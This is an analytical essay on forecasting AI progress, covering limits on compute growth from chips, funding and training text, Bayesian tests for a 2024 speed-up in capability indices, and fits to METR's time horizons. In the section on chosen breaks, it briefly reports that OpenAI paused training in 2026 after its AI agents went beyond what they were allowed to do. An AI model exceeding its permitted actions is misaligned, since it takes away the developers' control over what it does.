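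The supply of chips limits that too. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales. If the compute used in a training run grows fivefold a year, and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, each year's run needs 3.6 times as many chips as the last. Its share of the world's stock then grows 1.43-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year to maintain the same growth in compute. A developer able to increase its share tenfold could sustain this doubling for 3.3 years.

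There seems to be room for an increase of roughly that size. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold that year while the world's stock tripled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Each company also uses only a fraction of its compute to train the final model, and the rest goes to experiments and serving customers. But taking a larger share is a one-time gain, and training competes with serving customers for compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

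### Money and lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that growth would slow well before any physical limit. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They pay for a tenfold expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. The wait gets longer as the sums grow:

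| Main constraint | Investment by one developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

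Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Simply extrapolating OpenAI's compute gave a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and accounting for the longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. The argument applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI conceded that training runs might keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies shifted compute from other uses.

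Spending has not yet slowed. The extrapolation used growth of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI, but by November 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's growth at threefold and Anthropic's at fourfold. Lead times can also be shorter than usual, as when xAI completed the first Colossus in 122 days. But funding is getting harder to find. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on reserves, borrow or find outside investors.

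Even a very crude ceiling can usefully limit how long growth could last. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Epoch AI puts all the wages and salaries in the world at about $60 trillion a year, which is 1,500 times as much. If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold each year, it would pass that figure in 5.3 years. So even without knowing anything about chips or power, we can be confident that fourfold growth will end before 2032.

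### The stock of human text

Building factories can increase the supply of chips but not of text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when language models would use up the publicly available text, and later revised the estimate with data up to 2024.

The estimate starts from the web pages that search engines index. Google lists roughly 250 billion, each has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, the median is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to train on without hurting the model, but training on the same text several times can be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. These two adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

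The largest training datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would grow fortyfold in 4.2 years, to about 400 trillion tokens, the whole stock of available text. The median estimate for when datasets reach that size is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The amount of text also implies an amount of compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a standard rule for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. A dataset of *D* tokens therefore goes with

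training compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Compute-optimal training on 400 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Compute rises with the square of the data, so a developer who doubles the data can use four times as much compute.

Villalobos and colleagues thought that progress might continue after 2028 through synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models, or through learning from other kinds of data. They also reported that in 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a shortage of data would make scaling stagnate.

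In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses an existing model to write the training text for a new one, which will be trained with ten times as much compute. If the existing model reasons step by step, it uses ten times as much compute to write, and its output is about as good as that of a model trained with ten times the compute. The existing model has about a third as many parameters as the new one, and writing a token takes two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. For each parameter of the new model, a token therefore takes about 2 × 10 × 0.316, or 6.3, operations to write and six to train on, so generating the data roughly doubles the total compute needed. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers gain a doubling every five months, so if synthetic data works this well, running out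 of human text would delay them by about five months. If it doesn't, the supply of human text would limit further scaling.

The researchers called the evidence on synthetic data mixed. It works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. A model trained too heavily on its own output can get worse.

Since late 2024, developers have relied more and more on this kind of checking. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked. This takes a lot of compute but little new human text. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first such models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. So a shortage of text has not held back overall progress so far.

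This only partly answers the forecast, because the forecast's range runs to 2032 and developers can still find more text. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, also suggests that reasoning training may mostly bring out abilities a model has already learned from human text. If so, the stock of text still matters, and its effect has only been delayed. The post predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so repeating the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

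### From an uncertain ceiling to a date

All these ceilings are very uncertain, but rapid growth narrows the range of dates, as it did for Cotra's anchors. If the highest plausible ceiling is *k* times the lowest, and compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, then

years between the earliest and latest date = log(k) / log(g)

| Uncertainty about the ceiling | Growth of 2.5 times a year | 4 times | 5 times |
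|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Factor of 100 | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| Factor of 10,000 | 10.1 years | 6.6 years | 5.7 years |

If growth is fivefold a year, a forecaster who knows the ceiling only to within a factor of 100 can still place the date when growth must slow within a span of 2.9 years. Epoch AI's range for training data, the widest of its ranges for four constraints, covers a factor of more than 3,000, yet growth at that rate crosses it in five years.

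Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that training runs were about one-hundredth of the size at which chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that limit in 2.9 years unless developers found a way around it.

Suppose power across many sites sets a fixed ceiling on training compute somewhere between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP, with every point in that range equally probable on a logarithmic scale. Starting from Grok 4 and growing fivefold a year, training compute enters the range in October 2027 and leaves it in August 2030. Because the growth is exponential, it is equally likely to reach the ceiling on any date in that period. The hazard from this limit is zero until October 2027, 35% in the year after that and 54% in the next, and a break is certain within the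 third. The same kind of scale-invariant prior gives Lindy's law when applied to a trend's duration, but under Lindy's law the hazard falls every year.

The calculation assumes that the trend continues until it reaches the ceiling. If compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, which is Epoch AI's interval, it reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP between late 2028 and late 2029. But if growth had already slowed to 2.5-fold a year after Grok 4, the date would be the end of 2031. A forecaster who is unsure whether the trend will last that long has to include those slower paths, which makes the date less certain.

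The forecast also depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The stock of text on the web grows by 10% a year at most, but the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle towards that rate too. Compute growing fivefold a year would then gain on the stock only twofold a year, and crossing a hundredfold range of uncertainty about the ceiling would take 6.6 years, instead of 2.9 with a fixed ceiling. Once compute catches up with a moving ceiling, it keeps growing at the ceiling's rate, so in this example the prior for growth after the break should be centered on about 2.5-fold a year.

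### What slower compute would do to capabilities

A break in compute matters to most people only if it slows what AI systems can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute, and so on algorithms as well as hardware.
- Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing.

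From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew exponentially. In this model, that implies

future growth of the time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of the time horizon / past growth of compute)

Growth rate here means how fast the logarithm of a quantity increases. If compute slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth a year, its growth rate falls to 57% of what it was, and a time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 12.3 months. Each doubling would then take 5.3 months longer, so a milestone four doublings past the slowdown would come 21 months late, and one eight doublings past it would come 42 months late.

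Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, the slowdown delays the first AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. These forecasts extend the trend from 2019 to 2025, when the time horizon doubled every seven months, so if it has grown faster since, the dates should be earlier.

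To test the model, they compared smaller and larger versions of two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only compute differs. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as the model requires, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The rise slowed somewhat at the highest levels of compute. When they allowed for these diminishing returns, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. They do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

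Researchers disagree mainly about what drives algorithmic progress. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, capability would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing, because experiments would stop growing too. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability would in that case keep improving at about half its recent pace. In a version of the Whitfill model where human researchers also contribute, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, predicts that extra investment in algorithms would offset part of a compute slowdown. It also says AI systems will probably do much of AI research once their time horizons reach tens of hours.

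Whitfill and colleagues assume that AI systems can't speed up algorithmic progress without more hardware. If they could, capability would grow faster than the growth in compute implies. The delays the paper forecasts therefore depend on compute remaining the bottleneck in research.

### Breaks that people choose

No estimate of power or chips would have predicted that OpenAI would twice pause some of its training in 2026. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused the training of its latest models until it had more safeguards. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents had gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

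Growth in compute can resume at its old rate after a short pause, so such a pause is not a regime change. If compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause leaves it 6% below the old trend. A six-month pause would leave it lower by a factor of 2.2, though the gap might be smaller because chip factories would keep working. For a lasting change, companies or governments would have to adopt a permanent measure, such as a cap on the size of training runs or safety requirements that make every run take longer.

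The probability of such a rule depends on politics and on how AI systems behave, neither of which has much to do with how far compute is from a ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that argues existing trends can continue to the end of the decade, lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

A forecaster can treat this as a separate hazard and multiply the chances of avoiding each. In the example above, compute has a 58% chance of not hitting the power ceiling by the end of 2028. If a lasting political limit also has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance of avoiding one for two years is 90%, and the chance of avoiding both hazards is 52%. This calculation assumes that the hazards are independent, which they may not be, since the larger models that bring the power limit closer could also cause the incidents that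 lead to rules.

### Do new drivers arrive in time?

The researcher Lizka Vaintrob argues that people who reason from known limits on known sources of growth, as the arguments so far do, tend to predict slowdowns too early. In her account, someone points to a rising curve, and others answer that whatever drives it must run out. They are often right about that driver: transistors can't shrink forever, and companies run short of good training data. But then something unexpected takes over, so the curve is made up of successive S-curves, and the quantity people care about keeps rising in line with the naive forecast.

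She argues that analysts miss the replacement partly because existing obstacles are concrete, while alternatives that nobody has found are hard to imagine. Another reason is that the drivers people can name are often products of something broader, such as strong incentives to make progress, which lead people to look for another route when one closes. She concludes that forecasters should put some weight on the curve continuing, even when they can't say what would sustain it. She accepts that growth eventually meets physical limits, and does not expect it to be perfectly smooth.

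The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied that the argument does not account for the flat stretches. He asked why each new S-curve in a series should begin just as the last one ends. He pointed to the AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed. Another participant answered that the winters are hard to see in a graph of chess performance, so they may have interrupted enthusiasm more than progress. Others asked which kinds of trends simple extrapolation has predicted well. World population left its long-run trend decades ago, and anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong.

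Gregory Lewis, another researcher, accepts that nearly everything is ultimately an S-curve, but doubts that anyone can identify the turning point in advance. Early in a sigmoid, the data barely constrain where it will level off, so small changes in the analysis change the estimated ceiling enormously. He points out that even the universe is small on a logarithmic scale. Defensible analyses can place the limit nearby or at the point where AI uses all the energy of a star. He weakly favors an early turning point as a general prior. He thinks knowledge of the mechanism is usually much better evidence, but is not sure that this is true for AI.

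We can work out his example from the Sun's output of about 4 × 10^26 watts, which could power about 10^46 FLOP a year at the efficiency of an H100. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that amount in about 28 years. So even a ceiling this high limits the trend to a few decades. The dispute is about what happens within those decades, where a difference of ten years matters a great deal.

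The disagreement over timing is about how replacements arrive. Suppose new drivers of growth arrive at random, once every four years on average. The chance that none appears within two years after the old one fades is then 61%, so long flat stretches would be common, as titotal expects. If people search much harder when growth falters, and find one a year on average, the chance falls to 14%, which is closer to Vaintrob's picture. Reasoning models support her view, since they arrived before human text ran out, but they are a single case, and one that people remember because the replacement came.

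Her argument is also stronger for some curves than for others. Many things can raise a measure of capability, including better algorithms, new training methods and more compute. Training compute can grow in fewer ways, because more of it always requires chips, power and time. A forecaster who knows the limits on those can be fairly confident that fivefold growth in compute will end within several years, and still see a substantial probability that capabilities will not slow with it.

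## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Several measures of AI capability have risen faster since 2024 than before. If the change is real, the trend has already broken, and a forecaster who extends the whole record will expect too little progress. In April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 127. At the earlier pace, the top score would have been about 141 by November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that month, which would have taken more than another year and a half at the earlier pace.

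### How large the speed-up looks

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks at 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and keeps the 17 that set a record on release. It fits two straight lines that meet at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

| Data | When the faster pace begins | New pace divided by old |
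|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Ho and colleagues' capability score | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| METR's time horizon, earlier version, as fitted by Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| METR's time horizon, January 2026 version | 2024 (chosen in advance of the fit) | 2.2 |

The last row compares the doubling time since 2024 (89 days) with the doubling time over the full series since 2019 (196 days), both from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The ratio is 2.2, and it would be larger if the comparison used only the years before 2024, because the full series includes the fast years. But people chose 2024 as the dividing line after seeing the curve steepen around then, which makes the difference look more significant than it is.

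The top two rows rest on nearly the same evidence, because the index grew out of the method of Ho and colleagues and uses much of the same data. The size and date of the change are also uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

### Weighing a bend against a straight line

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone proves nothing. A Bayesian change-point analysis deals with this in four steps:

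- Give a prior probability to each possible number of breaks, for example 80% to none and 20% to one.
- For each number of breaks, spread a prior over the possible dates and over the growth rate in each segment.
- For every combination of dates and rates, calculate the likelihood of the observed scores. With independent errors, this is the product of the likelihoods of the segments.
- Average the likelihood over all the combinations, weighted by their priors. Dividing the average for one break by the average for none gives the Bayes factor, which multiplies the prior odds.

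The averaging penalizes extra parameters. Suppose a bend is equally likely to come in any of 24 months. For three of those months, a bend then makes the data 40 times as probable as a straight line does, and a bend in any other month makes them very improbable. The Bayes factor is 40 × 3/24, or 5, because most of the prior probability is on months that fit the data badly. A vague prior on the growth rates lowers the factor further in the same way.

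Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which approximates this average without requiring anyone to state the priors. The BIC divides each model's best-fit likelihood by the square root of the number of data points, once for every parameter. The bend adds two parameters, its date and the new slope, so with 17 data points the extra penalty is √17 × √17, or 17. The best bent line makes the data nearly 100 times as probable as the best straight line does, and dividing by 17 leaves a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of the bend.

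What that means depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of a break | Posterior if the evidence favors a break by 2 to 1 | Posterior if it favors a break by 5.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 19% |
| 20% | 33% | 59% |
| 50% | 67% | 85% |

The 4% prior comes from applying a rough base rate of one sharp change per century, drawn from the technologies AI Impacts studied, to the four years of Epoch's data. A forecaster who started with that prior would still think a break unlikely, but one who started above 15% would now think it more likely than not.

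The figure of 5.7 is probably too high. The calculation assumes that the points scatter independently around the line, but a strong model holds the record until something beats it. If shocks to progress persist, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, straight trends will appear to bend by chance more often than the calculation assumes. The fit also gives every score equal weight, although GPT-4's interval ran from 115 to 133. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index has since switched to a Bayesian model, which handles such uncertainty directly.

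Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated histories in which progress never sped up. It still reported a doubling of pace in 38% of them on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a detection would be only 2.6 times as likely when the pace had doubled as when it hadn't sped up. On the real data, the estimated new pace was 1.95 times the old, just short of the 2 they count as a detection. They call the method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

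### Why a stacking weight is not a probability

One reader of METR's work refitted its time horizons with a Bayesian model that allows for measurement error. In the version with a bend, the trend steepened in early 2024 to more than seven times its earlier slope. But a straight line fitted almost equally well. The bent line received 64% of the stacking weight, and the reader described the result as a lean toward a bend.

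The 64% is a stacking weight, not the probability that the trend broke. Stacking leaves out data points, has each model predict them, and looks for the weighted blend of models that predicts them best. The calculation includes no prior on which model is true, so two people who disagree completely about how often trends break get the same weight.

The weight can also stay well away from 0% and 100% however much data arrives, because if each model predicts better in some periods, the best blend uses both. A posterior probability would normally move towards certainty in whichever model was closer to the truth. When two models make nearly identical predictions, almost any blend does equally well, so the exact weight means little. A forecaster should therefore not convert the 64% weight into odds of 1.8 to 1 and multiply a prior by them.

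### Updating as each model comes out

Epoch AI could use the whole record, but a forecaster in mid-2024 had only one or two new models to judge from. Adams and MacKay's method suits this situation. It tracks the run length, which is the time since the last break. Before each observation, it moves a share of the probability, set by the hazard, from every existing run to a new one. It then multiplies each run's probability by the likelihood of the observation under that run, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

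Suppose a forecaster starts out certain that the old trend still holds and sets the hazard of a break at 10% per half-year. In each of the next three half-years, progress is fast enough to be twice as probable under a new regime as under the old trend. Before the first observation, the old trend has a probability of 90% and a new regime 10%. The observation doubles the new regime's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the old trend's at 0.9, so the probability of a break rises to 0.2/1.1, or 18%.

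| | After one half-year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a break, hazard 10% | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Probability of a break, hazard 1% | 2% | 6% | 13% |

A forecaster who uses the higher hazard needs only three mildly surprising results to consider a break more likely than not, while one who uses the lower hazard needs several more. In practice, the evidence also gets stronger with time, because a few periods of data after a break let the forecaster estimate the new growth rate and predict it more precisely.

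On simulated data with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues found that their method detected a doubling of pace within two or three months when every model sped up. Noise mattered much more than the size of the acceleration. Real changes may be harder to find than simulated ones because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, they may build up gradually, with no single start date.

### Was 2023 the exception?

The straight line before April 2024 hides an uneven record. Epoch AI's table of scores gives these rates for the best model available:

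| Period | Best score at the start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | 109 (GLaM) to 126 (GPT-4) | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | 126 (GPT-4) to 127 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 1 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | 127 (GPT-4 Turbo) to 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 17 |

On these figures, progress up to GPT-4 was not much slower than progress since 2024. The average before the bend is low mostly because almost nothing surpassed GPT-4 in the year after its release. The table exaggerates the contrast because the periods start and end at large leaps, and scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI says its conclusions hold without the pre-2023 scores, but if they are left out, only the slow year remains before the bend.

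Whether 2024 was a speed-up or a return to the normal pace matters more for the forecast than for the history. If the normal pace is 8 points a year and something raised it to 15, the forecaster needs to know whether that cause will last. If the normal pace was always near 15 and 2023 was a lull, the forecaster has less to explain and less reason to expect a return to 8.

### Reasoning models, reinforcement learning and spending

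The most popular explanation for a real speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this by fitting eight kinds of curve to the data up to a given date, measuring each curve's error over the following six months, then moving the date forward and repeating. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions on three of four measures (Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score). Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

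The dates fit this explanation less well. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend and just outside Epoch's 90% interval. Some earlier models were already ahead of the old trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model released in June 2024, had a time horizon of 19 minutes in METR's original data, compared with 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April.

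Part of the mismatch may come from the method. Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in late 2024, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to pass through the higher points, which would place the bend before the true change.

Reinforcement learning may be the underlying cause, because developers used it to train reasoning models and may have increased its use earlier. Epoch AI could not separate its effect from that of using more compute to answer each question, since both grew within the same few months. Which of them caused the faster pace affects how long it will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute. If that share goes from 1% to 50% in two years while total compute grows fivefold a year, compute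 for reinforcement learning grows about 35-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, and any further growth has to come from growth in the total.

More spending on larger training runs is a weaker explanation, because training compute was already growing steadily, and steady growth in an input does not by itself make progress speed up. Extra spending could still have mattered if developers spent it on reinforcement learning or on generating longer answers.

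The faster pace has lasted so far. Epoch AI's later estimate is 14 points a year, close to the 15.5 it found using data up to December 2025.

### Could the measurements have produced the bend?

Epoch's index and METR's time horizon agree, but they may not be independent evidence. Gregory Lewis suggests that both may contain the same distortion, because both join easier tests to harder ones at about the level that models reached in 2024.

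In Epoch's index, every benchmark has a slope, which measures how sharply it separates weaker from stronger models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. If reasoning models are especially good at these tests, adding more such tests tilts the index towards what those models do best. The gains in reasoning would be real, but the index would overstate how much overall progress had sped up.

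METR's tasks range from very short software actions to longer projects. A long project resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed, so a small improvement on each step can produce a large improvement on the whole project. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a project of twenty independent steps rises from 12% (0.90^20) to 36% (0.95^20). Steady improvement could therefore look slow while models are mastering the short tasks and fast once they reach the long ones.

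Lewis has some evidence that the two kinds of task do not fit together smoothly. If he alters the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, the model's estimated time horizon falls by about 25%, because METR fits one S-shaped curve to all the tasks. Perfect scores on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

METR's revision also shows that the choice of tasks affects the trend. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. METR explains that estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The revision raised the growth rate by 22%, which is substantial but much less than the doubling that the artefact would have to produce.

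The best evidence against the METR half of the objection is that reasoning and non-reasoning models follow different trend lines. An artefact that depends only on task length should make progress look faster for any model that reaches the long tasks, whatever its training. But most non-reasoning models are older and weaker, so too few reached those tasks to test this well. The different lines are also not evidence against the idea that new benchmarks favor reasoning models, since that would produce the same pattern.

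WeirdML, the measure that shows no acceleration, does not settle the matter either. It consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and a model has five attempts at each to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for this kind of work. Lewis thinks WeirdML shows no bend because it is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope, so nothing changes partway through. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a bend.

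A forecaster can include the artefact as a third hypothesis. Suppose the priors are 70% for no bend, 20% for a real speed-up and 10% for an artefact, and that the scores are 5.7 times as probable under either kind of bend as under a straight line. The posteriors are then 29%, 47% and 24%. A real speed-up is still twice as probable as an artefact, as it was before the data, because both hypotheses predict the same scores. Adding METR's data would not change that ratio if the artefact would bend METR's curve too.

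To separate the two, researchers would need tests that distinguish between models equally well at every level of difficulty, or evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks. Existing evidence is stronger for a speed-up in mathematics and programming, the natural targets for reinforcement learning, than for a general one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its tasks are much cleaner than real paid work and that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

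### A second bend at Anthropic?

In November 2026, METR reported another possible acceleration, this time at Anthropic, after its researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain.

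Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends partly on models the company has not released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could show a single step up with no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

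METR's caveats resemble those about 2024. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index favors tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But people had to look for a cause of the 2024 bend after seeing it, whereas researchers had long predicted that AI would speed up AI research. A forecaster who already expected this has a higher prior for the second bend and needs less evidence to accept it.

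### Learning about the next regime from the last few

Even a forecaster who is sure that the pace changed in 2024 has to allow for another change. Pesaran and colleagues do this for interest rates with a hierarchical prior, in which each regime's parameters are drawn from a common distribution. The center and spread of that distribution are unknown, but past regimes provide evidence about them.

A forecaster simulates many futures, drawing the date of each break from the hazard rate and the parameters of each new regime from the distribution that all regimes share.

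The method needs several past regimes. Suppose growth rates vary between regimes according to a normal distribution, the forecaster has non-informative priors on its mean and spread, and the rates in *K* past regimes are known exactly. The range for the next regime's rate is then

average past rate ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the past rates and *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. Epoch's two rates, 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, have an average of 11.9 and a standard deviation of 5.0. The table keeps those two numbers fixed and varies only the number of regimes:

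| Past regimes | 80% range for the next regime (points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1 | no finite range |
| 2 | −7 to 31 |
| 3 | 1 to 23 |
| 7 | 4 to 20 |
| 20 | 5 to 19 |

Pesaran and colleagues had seven regimes. With two, the forecast range includes negative growth, which is impossible for a record of best scores. With only one, there is no evidence of how much regimes differ. In both cases, the answer depends mostly on the forecaster's prior for how much regimes differ, which has to be based on other evidence, such as the history of other technologies.

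A third regime would not necessarily improve the forecast. If Anthropic's factor of 1.9 applied to the whole index, the new rate would be about 29 points a year, and the 80% range for the next regime's rate would be −6 to 41 points a year. The rate would also have nearly doubled at each change, but the hierarchical prior treats regimes as exchangeable, so it would give the same forecast if the fastest had come first. A forecaster who thinks the order matters has to model the acceleration, with a curve that keeps getting steeper.

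## Where the time-horizon curve goes next: exponential, sigmoid or faster

Forecasters have fitted METR's time horizons with straight lines, curves that level off and curves that keep getting steeper. Some reach a horizon of more than a century around 2030, while others almost certainly never reach a month. Most of them fit the past about equally well, so, as in Goodman's problem, forecasters have to use their priors to choose between them.

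### From task results to a trend line

METR calculates its trend in two stages. The first estimates a horizon for each AI model separately, in a way that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Skilled people attempt 228 tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For 29% of the tasks there are no usable times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times. METR assumes that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

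P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and chooses the *h* and β that best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The slope β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and the same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour.

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Fitting a straight line assumes that horizons grow exponentially, but the horizon estimates do not depend on that assumption because the first stage does not use release dates.

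### A sigmoid past its midpoint

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the same data fit a curve that is already levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁ × date + δ₂))

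Here γ is the ceiling and δ₁ the slope. The inflection point, where growth starts to slow, comes when the exponent is zero, on the date −δ₂/δ₁. In the best fit, this date is 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its original paper, but reported an inflection far in the future.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons were measured in minutes, which seems likely from the size of the numbers, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

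This comparison depends heavily on measuring the error in time instead of the logarithm of time. If a curve is 20% too low for a model with a three-hour horizon, it misses by 36 minutes and adds 1,296 to the sum of squares. The same 20% miss on a four-minute horizon is 0.8 minutes and adds 0.64. A curve can therefore get a low sum of squares by passing close to the last few models, almost regardless of how well it fits the first ten. METR's regression uses logarithms, so both misses count equally.

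Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted the sigmoid to minimize this error and METR fitted its line to minimize a different one. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the line has two, and they tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

Their second model treats a system's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

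The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason before answering. The researchers tried three shapes for the growth of the two components:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

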